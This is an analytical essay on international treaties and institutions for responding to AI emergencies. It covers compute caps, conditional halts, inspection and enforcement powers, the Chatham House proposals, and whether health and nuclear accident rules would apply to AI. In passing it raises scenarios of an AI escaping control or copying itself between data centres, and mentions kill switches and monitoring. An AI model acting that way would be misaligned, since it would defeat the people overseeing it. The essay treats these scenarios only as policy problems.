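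The reply is right about how treaties get made, but the proposed goal is much narrower than AI emergencies. Governments might agree to prevent superintelligence and still have no agreed response to a faulty model that shuts down a power grid, or to a criminal group that uses an ordinary model to attack hospitals. It is not clear that they share even the narrower goal, since some of them hope to build very powerful AI first. The Global Call for AI Red Lines also demands a treaty rather than an emergency procedure. The scientists and public figures who launched it in September 2025 asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that are never acceptable, with means of enforcement, but left the final list to them.

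### Treaties that limit training

The complaint about content is no longer literally true, because advocates have written complete drafts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains one of the first. It would ban any system that took more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic computer arithmetic steps) to develop, and would require states to regulate systems above 10²¹. The draft treats these numbers as imperfect proxies for what a model can do, and requires a conference to review the ban's threshold at least once a year.

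Article IV would require each state to develop at least one emergency response plan and show that it can quickly detect and halt dangerous development, for instance by stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses the limit. A state could also stop a dangerous model from spreading by shutting down the online interface through which customers' software uses it. States would have to test their plans regularly. Under Article VIII, national leaders would have a hotline for AI threats, and AI developers would have a similar channel and a duty to report evidence of danger. States would report suspected dangerous systems to the Security Council.

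These clauses are more practical than the headline ban, and they would remedy the weakest part of Truby's playbook. He asks governments to review whether their emergency powers cover AI, whereas this treaty would require its parties to show regularly that they could stop a model. But each state would still be responsible for its own halt. Miotti's draft does not create an international agency to verify compliance and only commits states to negotiate about one in good faith. Withdrawing online access also works only while the developer alone holds the weights, so it would not stop a stolen copy or a model that anyone can download.

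Governments could adopt Article IV without the ban, because a duty to test emergency plans makes sense whatever limit a state prefers, even none. The article alone would probably attract more signatures than the full draft. Miotti would presumably think it inadequate, since the ban is meant to prevent the emergency from ever happening.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a conditional AI safety treaty in a late 2024 article in TIME. The signatories, which should include at least the United States and China, would promise to halt any potentially unsafe training once AI safety institutes decided that AI had come too close to escaping human control. Development could continue until then, and even afterwards for any general model whose developer could show a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year.

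This design is built more directly around a trigger than any of the others. It appeals politically because states give up nothing until the danger is close, but that moment is hard to recognise. The article describes 0.002% as the risk that society accepts from nuclear reactors, while Cass-Beggs and colleagues give a limit of one in 10,000 a year for severe core damage, which is five times looser. Whichever figure is right, engineers can estimate such risks from a reactor's design and the record of its components, but nobody has a comparable method for AI. Scher and colleagues think that no one can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do, so they would limit computation instead of capability.

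A workable treaty would also have to settle who can order a halt. The safety institutes are independent of AI companies, but they belong to governments and cannot enforce their own findings. An American institute that declared the threshold crossed would be asking its own government to stop the country's most valuable companies, perhaps while a Chinese institute was still undecided. The treaty would have to specify whether one institute's finding binds all parties. It would also need provisions for a model that had already escaped, because a promise to stop training would not contain it.

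### The most detailed emergency powers

The draft by Scher and colleagues goes much further than any of these. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first two members of its Executive Council. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The ban would cover new models trained with as much computation as some that companies have already released, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

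Owners would have to use a monitored facility for any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would have to run continuously for two years to reach 10²⁴. The limit becomes less safe as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations could produce what now takes 10²⁴, and the same 16 chips could finish it in about a week. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, though Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea.

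Several clauses amount to emergency powers:

| Power | Who may use it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change the limits on training, chip clusters or research at once | Director-General | Inaction would pose a security risk; the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it |
| Pause a training run, or a whole class of them | Technical body | Monitoring shows worrying abilities or behaviour |
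| Require owners to switch off AI chips | Technical body | Inspectors cannot otherwise be sure that nobody is using the chips for banned activities |
| Send inspectors to a suspected site | Executive Council, by consensus | The host country must admit them within 24 hours; no more than 20 inspections per country a year |
| Demand an explanation from another state | Any party | The other state must acknowledge within 36 hours and explain within 5 days |
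| Sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities | Any party | Credible evidence of a violation aimed at superintelligence; last resort; the Council reviews the action |

This is the only design that gives an international official authority to act before governments finish discussing the matter. The Director-General could outlaw a type of training overnight by lowering a threshold, and the 30-day limit is a sensible check on that power. The order to switch off chips could help against a model that was already running, a case the other treaties barely address.

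But these powers are weakest against the United States and China, where they would matter most. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and inspections require consensus, so either country could cancel a pause on a training run at home and refuse an inspection on its own soil. Either country's inspectors can prevent a declared run from starting, which is a strong safeguard, but it does not help with undeclared runs. If one country suspected the other of hiding something, it could rely on its own intelligence services, exercise its right to an explanation within five days, impose sanctions, and then use force.

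The draft's most alarming clause, on the use of force, would allow pre-emptive attacks even on countries that never joined, and the parties would agree in advance not to treat such attacks as aggression or to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that states would act this way anyway if they believed humanity's survival was at stake, and that stating the conditions openly would strengthen deterrence and discourage abuse. They may be right about deterrence. But in an emergency, officials would be working from incomplete evidence, and an air strike on a data centre that turned out to be harmless could start a war between nuclear powers. The parties to a treaty also cannot sign away the rights of a country that has not joined it.

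Time is another problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state up to ten days to answer a request for clarification. The proposed agreement to prevent superintelligence shortens this to five because digital developments spread so quickly, and acknowledges that even five may be too long. A failure that spreads through software could do most of its damage before the state had to reply. An accident involving a permitted model would probably not trigger these powers at all, since the agreement is meant to prevent superintelligence and lets existing AI services continue.

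### Whether the leading states would sign

A treaty of this kind would achieve little without the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues, who support one, write that neither country was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so each country has a reason to refuse unless the other accepts. They argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger, because even a 10% chance of human extinction far exceeds the risk governments tolerate in other industries. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

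This answer assumes that leaders accept that the risk of extinction is 10%, which is the hardest step. Those who did might well sign, but many do not, and experts differ widely. A public statement can show that voters are worried, but it can't create the mutual trust that inspections require. Chesterman's history of nuclear control describes a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed an international organisation with exclusive control over every aspect of atomic power, and the Soviet Union, suspicious of their motives, rejected it. The IAEA, created eleven years later, had a much smaller role and offered its members access to nuclear technology in return for their restraint.

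A disaster might change governments' minds. Chesterman expects that if states have not accepted a duty to notify others before the first true AI emergency, they will probably do so soon afterwards, as they did for nuclear accidents within months of Chernobyl. The two treaties they agreed in 1986 covered reporting accidents and providing assistance, but did not give anyone the power to shut down a reactor. The precedent suggests that a crisis could produce the modest parts of these proposals fairly quickly, but it offers little evidence about whether a crisis could produce the rest.

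Scher and colleagues also propose building up to their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence between states. The first stage would look much like what Truby recommends, and a government could support it without believing in superintelligence. However, the final goal could deter governments from joining the early stages. A state that has no intention of admitting foreign inspectors to its data centres may hesitate to share even a list of contacts if its partners describe the list as the first step towards inspection.

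## The case for extending the bodies that already exist

Supporters of the extension view agree with the treaty advocates that present law is not enough, because no existing body has a clear mandate to deal with an AI emergency, and with Truby that a powerful new agency is out of reach for now. They would therefore give new tasks to bodies that already have staff and budgets, and prepare agreements that governments could sign once a crisis had changed their minds.

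The most complete version of this view is the Chatham House paper of March 2026, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no reason to constrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. They would prefer governments to agree before any disaster, and call preparing for one "explicitly second-best".

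The case for extending existing bodies rests on the claim that in a crisis, governments use the mandates, forums and emergency procedures they already have and rarely create new ones. After Chernobyl, for example, governments agreed on nuclear safety partly because the IAEA gave them a place to negotiate. If the claim is right, the preparations governments make before the first AI emergency will largely determine what they can do during it and what rules they adopt afterwards.

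### Three past crises

The evidence comes from desk research and expert interviews on three crises. The main success was the response to the global financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed in many countries at once, and more than $2 trillion in asset value disappeared. Central banks and finance ministries responded with emergency loans, guarantees and bailouts. The G20 became the main forum for economic coordination, the Financial Stability Board replaced an older forum, and the Basel III rules tightened capital requirements for banks. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the success to four conditions: the harm struck all the major economies, experts understood how it was spreading, capable institutions already existed, and a few officials had the authority to act fast.

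The response to the WannaCry attack of May 2017 was partly successful. The ransomware, which encrypted files and demanded payment to release them, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It locked files at over a third of the trusts that run Britain's public hospitals, and some trusts shut down their systems because central advice had not reached them in time. The attack cost the health service £92 million. Britain's recently founded National Cyber Security Centre worked with private companies, largely through informal contacts, and the government later centralised its response to cyber crises. Little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared procedures.

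Wilkinson and colleagues use COVID-19 as their example of failure. The WHO declared an emergency in January 2020, but governments set their own policies, ranging from Sweden's mostly voluntary measures to China's strict "zero-COVID" policy. Estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Wilkinson and colleagues blame a weakened WHO without enforcement powers, disputes over the origin of the virus, the politicisation of scientific advice, and competition for vaccines.

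They conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when the harm is undeniable, affects all major powers equally, and falls in a field with trusted experts and existing ways to coordinate. On this account, an AI failure that froze every large financial market would be a better basis for agreement than an attack that one great power blamed on another.

Three cases cannot establish a general rule, though, and Wilkinson and colleagues do not claim a comprehensive audit. They chose these crises because the responses differed, which makes the comparison instructive but doesn't show how often crises follow the same pattern. The financial crisis also met all four conditions while COVID-19 failed several at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of the missing conditions was decisive.

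The cases also don't clearly favour old institutions over new ones. The G20 countries created the Financial Stability Board in April 2009, during the financial crisis, and one could as easily call it a new body as an enlarged version of its predecessor. The National Cyber Security Centre was new when WannaCry struck, so its performance supports founding a specialised body before a crisis as much as extending an old one. An independent researcher, not an official, stopped the ransomware by buying a domain name. During COVID-19, the WHO already had the power to declare an emergency and used it. Wilkinson and colleagues can reply that the WHO was too weak, but an advocate of new institutions would say the same.

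The paper also focuses more on the rules that follow a crisis than on the response in the first hours. Basel III may have made later banking failures less likely, but it did not help contain those of 2008. For AI emergencies, the three cases support only the more modest conclusion that officials who already have authority, expertise and contacts act sooner than those who have to acquire them. That is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't settle whether an existing body or a new one should do so.

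### Treaties drafted before the crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties now and keep them ready until adoption is politically possible. Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons, gases used mainly in cooling equipment, to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. An American-led draft was ready years before enough governments supported it, so governments could move quickly once that support came. Informal talks alongside the official negotiations let delegates explore ideas without committing their governments.

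A ready-made AI agreement would need a fixed core. States would agree in advance on its scope, main obligations, technical terms and implementation, and in general terms on how to manage compliance. Governments could then select additional modules to fit the event. One module might bring in health authorities after someone used AI to design a pathogen, and another might bring in central banks after a market failure. Crossing pre-agreed red lines could trigger particular procedures, such as threat reporting when AI contributes to the design of a biological weapon. The agreement would also need an amendment process, and would rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible.

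The Kigali precedent is weaker than it looks because governments were amending a treaty with established institutions and almost universal membership, and AI has nothing comparable. They also had years to do it, and the amendment they adopted in October 2016 did not enter into force until January 2019. An emergency agreement could avoid that delay with a provisional application clause, which lets states apply a treaty before it enters into force. But negotiators would have to include the clause, and governments would still have to accept it during the crisis.

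Another problem is that Chatham House recommends leaving enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until the approval stage. This makes a draft easier to produce, but AI negotiations are most likely to fail on those questions, and governments would have to face them when they had the least time. Chatham House suggests holding informal talks at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, according to El Espectador. Yet Wilkinson and colleagues themselves worry that the UN's search for consensus will reduce any text on AI to the lowest common denominator.

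A duty to warn has to be in force before a crisis begins, so it belongs in something like the hybrid convention that Villalobos and Maas recommend rather than in a dormant draft. Dormant drafts make more sense for powers that governments refuse to grant today but might accept after a disaster, such as access for foreign inspectors.

### Crisis powers for AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes already test models together, and their agreements with leading developers give them access that other public bodies lack. Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving them a formal role in crisis response as well as research, placing some of their staff closer to political decision-makers, and strengthening their ties to industry. Politicians would first have to provide stable funding and decide which agency leads. The British institute began with £100 million over two years, which the paper estimates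 is less than major AI companies spend in a week.

Governments would also prepare emergency powers that take effect automatically when an event meets a preset condition. Officials could then demand data from companies, restrict a system temporarily and open international channels, subject to judicial limits and public scrutiny. Truby's playbook lacks a legal basis for slowing or stopping a company's service, and these powers would supply one. Developers would build in "kill switches" to shut a system down and "circuit breakers" to interrupt a model whose output might, for example, solve the main problem holding up a chemical attack, though neither safeguard would help much with a stolen copy.

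Companies may stop cooperating with an institute that can give them orders. The institutes' access depends on goodwill, and companies have a reason to share results later, or to share less, if a worrying result could get their product taken off the market. The institute might then gain authority in a crisis but lose early warning that one is coming.

A government could have the institute diagnose the problem and a minister decide whether to issue an order. That would help if the institute passed on only the findings that met the agreed trigger and kept the rest confidential. But a company cares more about losing its product than about which office signs the order, so it would probably still have an incentive to hold back information. Compulsory access would be a stronger answer, although it would require new legislation in most countries.

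Companies already face some of this risk. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay from June 2026, describes how the US government set up voluntary reviews of AI models before release. The government then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using models made by the American company Anthropic, which had to disable two of them. If officials who rely on voluntary access can already take a model offline through another law, a formal crisis power might discourage cooperation less than the objection assumes. El Espectador reported in September that the heads of Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI have since called for AI companies to accept outside evaluators in their laboratories. This is encouraging, but a company can withdraw a voluntary offer just when an evaluator finds something serious.

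Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that when nobody will open a system to inspection, third parties could watch for unusual behaviour through its public interfaces, as financial regulators monitor markets before they examine a bank's internal practices. An institute could also monitor a foreign model this way without asking its developer. Such monitoring would miss anything that happened inside a laboratory before release, where a loss of control might well begin.

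### Rapid-response teams and who they leave out

The paper's most concrete international proposal is for teams of technical experts who could help diagnose an AI crisis and contain it across borders. The WHO already brings together medical experts from different countries during outbreaks, and many countries have computer incident response teams for cyberattacks. Wilkinson and colleagues would base the AI teams in the international network of safety institutes, starting with countries that already share intelligence or work closely together, such as those in the EU, the G7, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries. A formal international organisation might follow.

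There are good reasons to begin with allies. A team investigating a dangerous model would handle details of security flaws that an adversary could exploit, and experts are more likely to share these with people they trust. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, panellists at a discussion of AI safety raised the similar idea of an international incident-response centre, and a Malaysian minister described ASEAN's AI safety network.

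But all the groupings that Wilkinson and colleagues name exclude China, which builds some of the most capable models. If a Chinese model failed, an allied team would need records and engineers that only the developer or the Chinese government could provide. Beijing might also treat the team's diagnosis as an accusation. The paper identifies disputes over origin and blame as a major reason governments cooperated badly on COVID-19, and a team drawn entirely from one side could easily start the same dispute over AI. Back-channels between decision-makers, which the paper also recommends, would help. The planned hotline between the United States and China is the obvious candidate, though it connects only two governments.

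Most developing countries would also be outside the teams. The Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that countries in Africa and the wider Global South mostly use advanced models made elsewhere, yet may bear a disproportionate share of the harm from fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks. They therefore have a strong interest in a UN role. Wilkinson and colleagues' account of the financial crisis supports this complaint, since poorer countries suffered but had little say in the rules that followed. To avoid repeating this, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend regional crisis hubs and shared monitoring facilities. Allies could also promise that their teams would help any state that asked, which would cost little and wouldn't require them to share secrets in normal times.

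A broader coalition is possible without either leading power. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and South Africa to pool money for AI safety research, share testing facilities and set up common incident-monitoring systems. They would make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests and independent audits. Unlike the rapid-response teams, they would then have leverage over American and Chinese companies. But that leverage might not get them information quickly in an emergency, because threatening to close a market works better before a model is released than after it has escaped.

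### What Chinese and Western scientists agreed in Venice

Scientists from both sides have agreed on a more inclusive starting point. They met in Venice in September 2024 for the third International Dialogue on AI Safety, whose participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Tsinghua University professors Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks each state to develop an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory. These authorities would then draw up a global contingency plan for severe incidents. They would also commit to registering models, reporting incidents and setting "tripwires", or warning conditions that call for action.

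Much of this fits the extension view, because some countries could give the job to an existing safety institute. But the signatories also called for an international body to bring the authorities together and ensure that states adopt minimum safeguards. Later the body could set standards for verification, and states could enforce them by restricting access to their markets.

Press and organisers' accounts make the proposal sound closer to existing arrangements than it is. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), published by the organisation that hosted the meeting, mentions agreements between national authorities but no international body. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI could soon be beyond our control*, includes the body but presents it as a long-term goal. The statement itself calls the body "a critical initial coordination mechanism" and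 proposes a stricter system for the longer term, to prevent dangerous models from being developed at all. The signatories therefore support creating a new institution early, although its first job would be coordination.

The agreement matters because it shows that experts from China and the West can settle on the same emergency measures, but it is much weaker evidence that their governments can. Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor who helped convene the meeting, said that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a source for policy. Scientists' signatures do not bind their governments, however, and using a statement as a source is easier than accepting its tripwires.

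### Several overlapping bodies

If governments widened every relevant mandate, several bodies would still be working on AI at once. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, treats this as both likely and useful. A "regime complex" is a set of overlapping international arrangements in which no institution has authority over the others. Climate policy works this way, since treaties, scientific panels, development banks and groups of cities each do part of the work. Klein and Patrick expect AI to need a few new institutions, but more often wider mandates for existing ones.

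They give three reasons for accepting the untidiness. Different bodies can work on scientific assessment, military uses and access for poorer countries at the same time. Governments can choose a different membership for each problem, including every country where necessary and only a few capable ones where speed matters more. Governments can also make progress through informal agreements while treaties remain impossible. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, is based on a memorandum of understanding among its members and is housed and funded by the Bank for International Settlements.

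Klein and Patrick think crisis response may be a more feasible area for early cooperation than other parts of collective security. They suggest learning from international efforts to track asteroids, in which countries share observations and plan for a very unlikely disaster. These efforts show that governments will sometimes prepare for remote dangers. However, an AI developer may have both the motive and the ability to conceal a failure, whereas nobody gains by hiding an asteroid and astronomers anywhere can look for it.

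They also admit that overlapping bodies can leave gaps, duplicate each other's work and let states choose whichever forum suits them. This is mostly an inconvenience in normal times, but it could be much more serious in an emergency, because a cyber agency, a financial regulator and a safety institute might each wait for another to act, or send governments conflicting advice. Klein and Patrick propose that countries negotiate shared principles from the outset. Governments would need something more specific for emergencies, such as a rule that one named body takes charge until the cause is known.

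*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), an article in a University of California, Davis law journal, supports a similar division of labour but is less committed to existing bodies. It argues for targeted international regimes that each address a single problem, reasoning that a narrower subject makes agreement easier. Its main example is armed conflict, especially autonomous weapons, which it considers ready for international regulation. Klein and Patrick are more pessimistic about regulating these weapons, since the United States and other military powers have resisted restrictions on them. A narrow subject evidently does not guarantee agreement when the states that matter most want to preserve their freedom of action. Targeted regimes also work best when officials know which problem they have, and they may not know this in the first hours of an AI emergency.

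Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Urgency alone does not favour a new treaty over wider mandates for existing bodies, and Koh has worked on an approach that needs neither. During the pandemic, he and other experts formed the Oxford Process, which produced statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations against targets such as health care and elections. More than 100 leaders in the field signed each statement. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* quotes Koh as saying that the groups then developing such norms "were all stalemated", and reports that the Oxford Process planned to take up AI too. Lawyers could use the same method to clarify what governments already owe one another in an AI emergency, but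 not to give a safety institute new powers or to decide which of several bodies should take charge.

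## Whether health and nuclear emergency rules reach AI, and how well they have worked

Of the treaties Truby cites, the International Health Regulations and the two nuclear accident conventions come closest to the playbook he wants for AI. They combine triggers, duties to warn, contact points available around the clock, and an organisation that passes warnings on. Governments have also used them in real emergencies. Their wording may already cover some AI emergencies, and governments could copy their rules for the others if those rules have worked well.

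### How a health warning becomes a declared emergency

The Health Regulations, which governments rewrote after the SARS outbreak of 2003, have 196 states as parties. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text. Each state must keep a national focal point, an office that the WHO can reach at all times. When officials learn of a possible threat, they follow a flow chart in Annex 2. A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new subtype of human influenza always goes to the WHO. For any other event of possible international concern, including an illness with no known cause, officials answer four questions:

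1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A state must notify the WHO if it answers yes to two of the questions. Under the guidance, an event can count as serious even before many people fall ill, or because the country needs outside help to control it. The answer to the fourth question can be yes merely because foreign officials or journalists have asked for more information.

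Once officials finish their assessment, the state has 24 hours to notify the WHO. Annex 1 expects officials to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so three days could pass between the first report to the capital and the notification. Where officials know too little to answer the four questions, Article 8 advises them to keep the WHO informed anyway. This is a sensible way to handle suspected emergencies, and an AI protocol could copy it without first defining "credible".

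The WHO can act on information from other sources without waiting for a state to report itself. It asks the government concerned to verify the information, and the government must send an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government then declines the WHO's help, the WHO should tell other states what it knows when the risk is large enough. Truby's playbook has no equivalent of this rule, which may be the Regulations' most useful one for AI because it gives a silent government less control over what its neighbours learn.

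The WHO's Director-General decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern", defined as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected state and seeks advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The state can present its views to the committee but cannot postpone its meeting. The Director-General can declare an emergency even if the state disagrees.

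A declaration leads to temporary recommendations on matters such as screening and travel, which lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The Regulations define these recommendations as "non-binding advice". States may take stricter measures if no less restrictive measure would reasonably give the same protection. A state that significantly disrupts international traffic must explain why within 48 hours, and the WHO can ask it to reconsider. Arbitration is available only against states that have agreed to it.

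### A pathogen is covered and a blackout mostly isn't

An outbreak caused by an AI-designed pathogen would clearly fall within the Regulations, which define disease as an illness or medical condition that could cause significant harm, "irrespective of origin or source". Officials could apply them without knowing that anyone had used AI, or even that the outbreak was deliberate. This is the best example for the view that existing law suffices, since the whole procedure would apply to a major kind of AI emergency without amendment.

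The procedure would deal only with the disease. Temporary recommendations concern people, baggage, cargo, containers, vehicles, goods and parcels, and the Regulations define goods as tangible products. They also exclude law enforcement and security measures from the definition of health measures. The Director-General could therefore recommend screening air passengers, but would have no clear authority under these rules to recommend that a company withdraw the model that helped design the pathogen. If the same people were preparing a second release, stopping them would depend on police and national law.

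The Regulations define an event as a manifestation of disease or "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". If an AI system shut down a region's electricity and stopped its hospitals and waterworks, the effect on health would be serious and the event would be unexpected. Two of the notification questions would then be answered yes, and a cautious health ministry might notify the WHO. But the Director-General could not declare an emergency unless disease threatened to cross a border. If untreated water started a cholera outbreak that might reach a neighbouring country, the Regulations would apply to the outbreak but not to the failure that caused it.

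The International Health Regulations would not cover the collapse of a payment network, or a model copying itself between foreign data centres, because Article 2 limits the response to public health risks. That limit would exclude economic chaos even if it eventually made people ill, since otherwise almost every disaster would count as a health emergency.

### The amendments and the states that refused them

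Member states adopted the latest amendments in June 2024, and these took effect for most parties on 19 September 2025. Four states had a year longer because they had rejected earlier amendments that shortened the timetable. The 2024 amendments add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a communicable disease must be doing, or be at high risk of doing, three things: spreading widely, exceeding the capacity of health systems, and disrupting society or the economy. It must also require rapid international action. The capacity condition resembles Truby's, but it clearly refers to the capacity of the affected states.

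The new level does not make the WHO's recommendations binding, and the committee that the amendments create to help states carry out the Regulations is expressly "non-punitive". The United States and Italy rejected the amendments anyway. *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*, a report by the Italian news agency 9colonne, quotes the American health secretary, Robert Kennedy Jr., and secretary of state, Marco Rubio, as saying that the changes risked "undermining our sovereign right to determine our own health policy". The text hardly supports this, since Article 3 recognises that right. But the refusal is a warning to anyone drafting AI rules that a government can object on grounds of sovereignty even to a text that requires very little of it. An American objection would matter for AI because the United States is home to many of the companies whose models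 an AI protocol would have to cover.

### From first notice to declaration

The procedure can be quick. *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* reports that the first Emergency Committee met by teleconference in April 2009, during the influenza pandemic, within 48 hours of the decision to convene it.

The response to Ebola went much worse. The first known patient of the West African outbreak, a two-year-old boy in Guinea, fell ill on 28 December 2013. The WHO announced Guinea's notification on 23 March 2014, and the Director-General declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days later. By January 2016 the WHO had counted 28,602 cases and 11,301 deaths.

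Annex 2 always requires an assessment for Ebola, and the notice arrived four and a half months before the declaration, so neither a missing trigger nor a government's failure to report explains the delay. One reason for the delay was that the outbreak seemed to be fading. *Ebola Virus Disease 2013-2014 Outbreak in West Africa* reports that new suspected cases fell during May, then rose sharply at the end of the month in two more districts of Guinea and appeared in Sierra Leone. The fall makes the hesitation in May understandable, but it doesn't explain the next two months of delay.

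*Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* also blames the criteria. In the Regulations, a country's need for outside help to control an outbreak is only one of many considerations, and it ranks below others such as the number of cases. The article argues that this need should become a primary condition for declaring an emergency, because the epidemic quickly overwhelmed the region's health services. This seems right, and it supports Truby's definition, which treats the capacity to cope as a main element.

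With COVID-19 the interval was much shorter, at 30 days. The WHO's office in China picked up a public notice about pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. The Emergency Committee had already met on 22 and 23 January, when the WHO took an extra day to deliberate and then decided not to declare (Pillinger, *Politics & PHEIC Declarations*, a column written at the time). The committee met again a week later, and the WHO declared the emergency on its recommendation, according to Jee (2020), one of the committee's 15 members, in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*.

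*The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that the WHO did not properly interpret and apply the legal criteria to COVID-19. The definition allows a declaration before a disease has spread widely, because it refers to a risk to other states and a response that is "potentially" required. A committee will declare an emergency later if it treats the declaration as a judgment of how bad things already are rather than as a warning. More precise criteria would help only if the committee saw the declaration as a warning.

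National officials have trouble with the criteria too. In 2009 Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues invited 193 national focal points to apply Annex 2 to ten fictitious events. Those who replied mostly agreed on the events that plainly needed reporting but split almost evenly on the others. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) recommended more prescriptive criteria and training for the people who report. An AI severity scale would probably need both even more, because nobody has experience of AI emergencies comparable to health officials' long, shared experience of outbreaks.

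Some of the disagreement is about who should have the power to declare an emergency. *From PHEIC to PHECs*, an article from February 2026, defends the decision of Africa's public health agency to create its own category of continental emergency, and notes that the WHO's committees have often been criticised for their membership and reasoning. In August 2024 the African agency declared an emergency over mpox one day before the WHO did. The two bodies agreed that time, but the precedent suggests that an AI co-ordinator would not remain the only body declaring emergencies if countries across a region felt ignored.

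### What states did with the travel advice

After declaring the Ebola emergency, the WHO advised against general travel bans. In *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, Rhymer and Speare (2016) checked what states had done. In March and April 2015 they searched government, travel and news websites, wrote to embassies where the results were unclear, and obtained usable information on 187 of the 196 parties. Of those 187, 58 (31%) had exceeded or disregarded the advice. Forty-three refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread transmission, eight demanded a medical certificate, six imposed quarantine, and one excluded citizens of the affected countries.

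They included rich countries such as Australia and Canada, which both restricted entry, though Australia insisted that its measures were not a travel ban. Europe mostly followed the advice, and only one of its 53 countries refused entry, compared with 15 of 35 in the Americas. Some measures also made little medical sense. A certificate stating that a traveller was free of the virus could give border officials false confidence, because an infected person could go up to 21 days without symptoms and a test might miss the virus until the third day of illness.

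The 31% figure shows how little the WHO can do about a government that ignores it. Rhymer and Speare call the lack of clear consequences a weakness of the Regulations, and report that the WHO relies on peer pressure and public knowledge instead. The figure does not show that all 58 states broke the law, because the advice was not binding and the Regulations allow stricter measures under some conditions. It also covers a single outbreak, many months after the declaration, and about a third of the data came from sources other than official websites.

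Travel bans may also discourage future warnings, because governments see that a state that reports an outbreak promptly can have its neighbours close their borders. The same could happen with AI if a government warned others about a failing model and they banned all of the company's products, including those that didn't use the model. A notification protocol would work better if other states promised to restrict only the systems actually in doubt. The Ebola figures suggest that some states would break even that promise, but the notifying state would at least have grounds to object.

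### What the nuclear conventions require

The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) and *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) both opened for signature on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl. The early notification convention entered into force a month later, which was unusually fast, partly because it needed the consent of only three states. Other states took much longer to join. Algeria, for example, signed in 1987 but did not ratify until 2004, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

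The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), cited here from the Centre for International Law's unofficial copy, applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". It covers every nuclear reactor, fuel and waste plants, the transport of radioactive material, and the use of radioisotopes in medicine, industry and spacecraft. The state responsible must "forthwith" notify the states at risk and the IAEA, then promptly supply details such as the exact location, the assumed or established cause and the expected movement of the release. The IAEA passes the notice on and keeps an up-to-date list of contact points, which must be available continuously.

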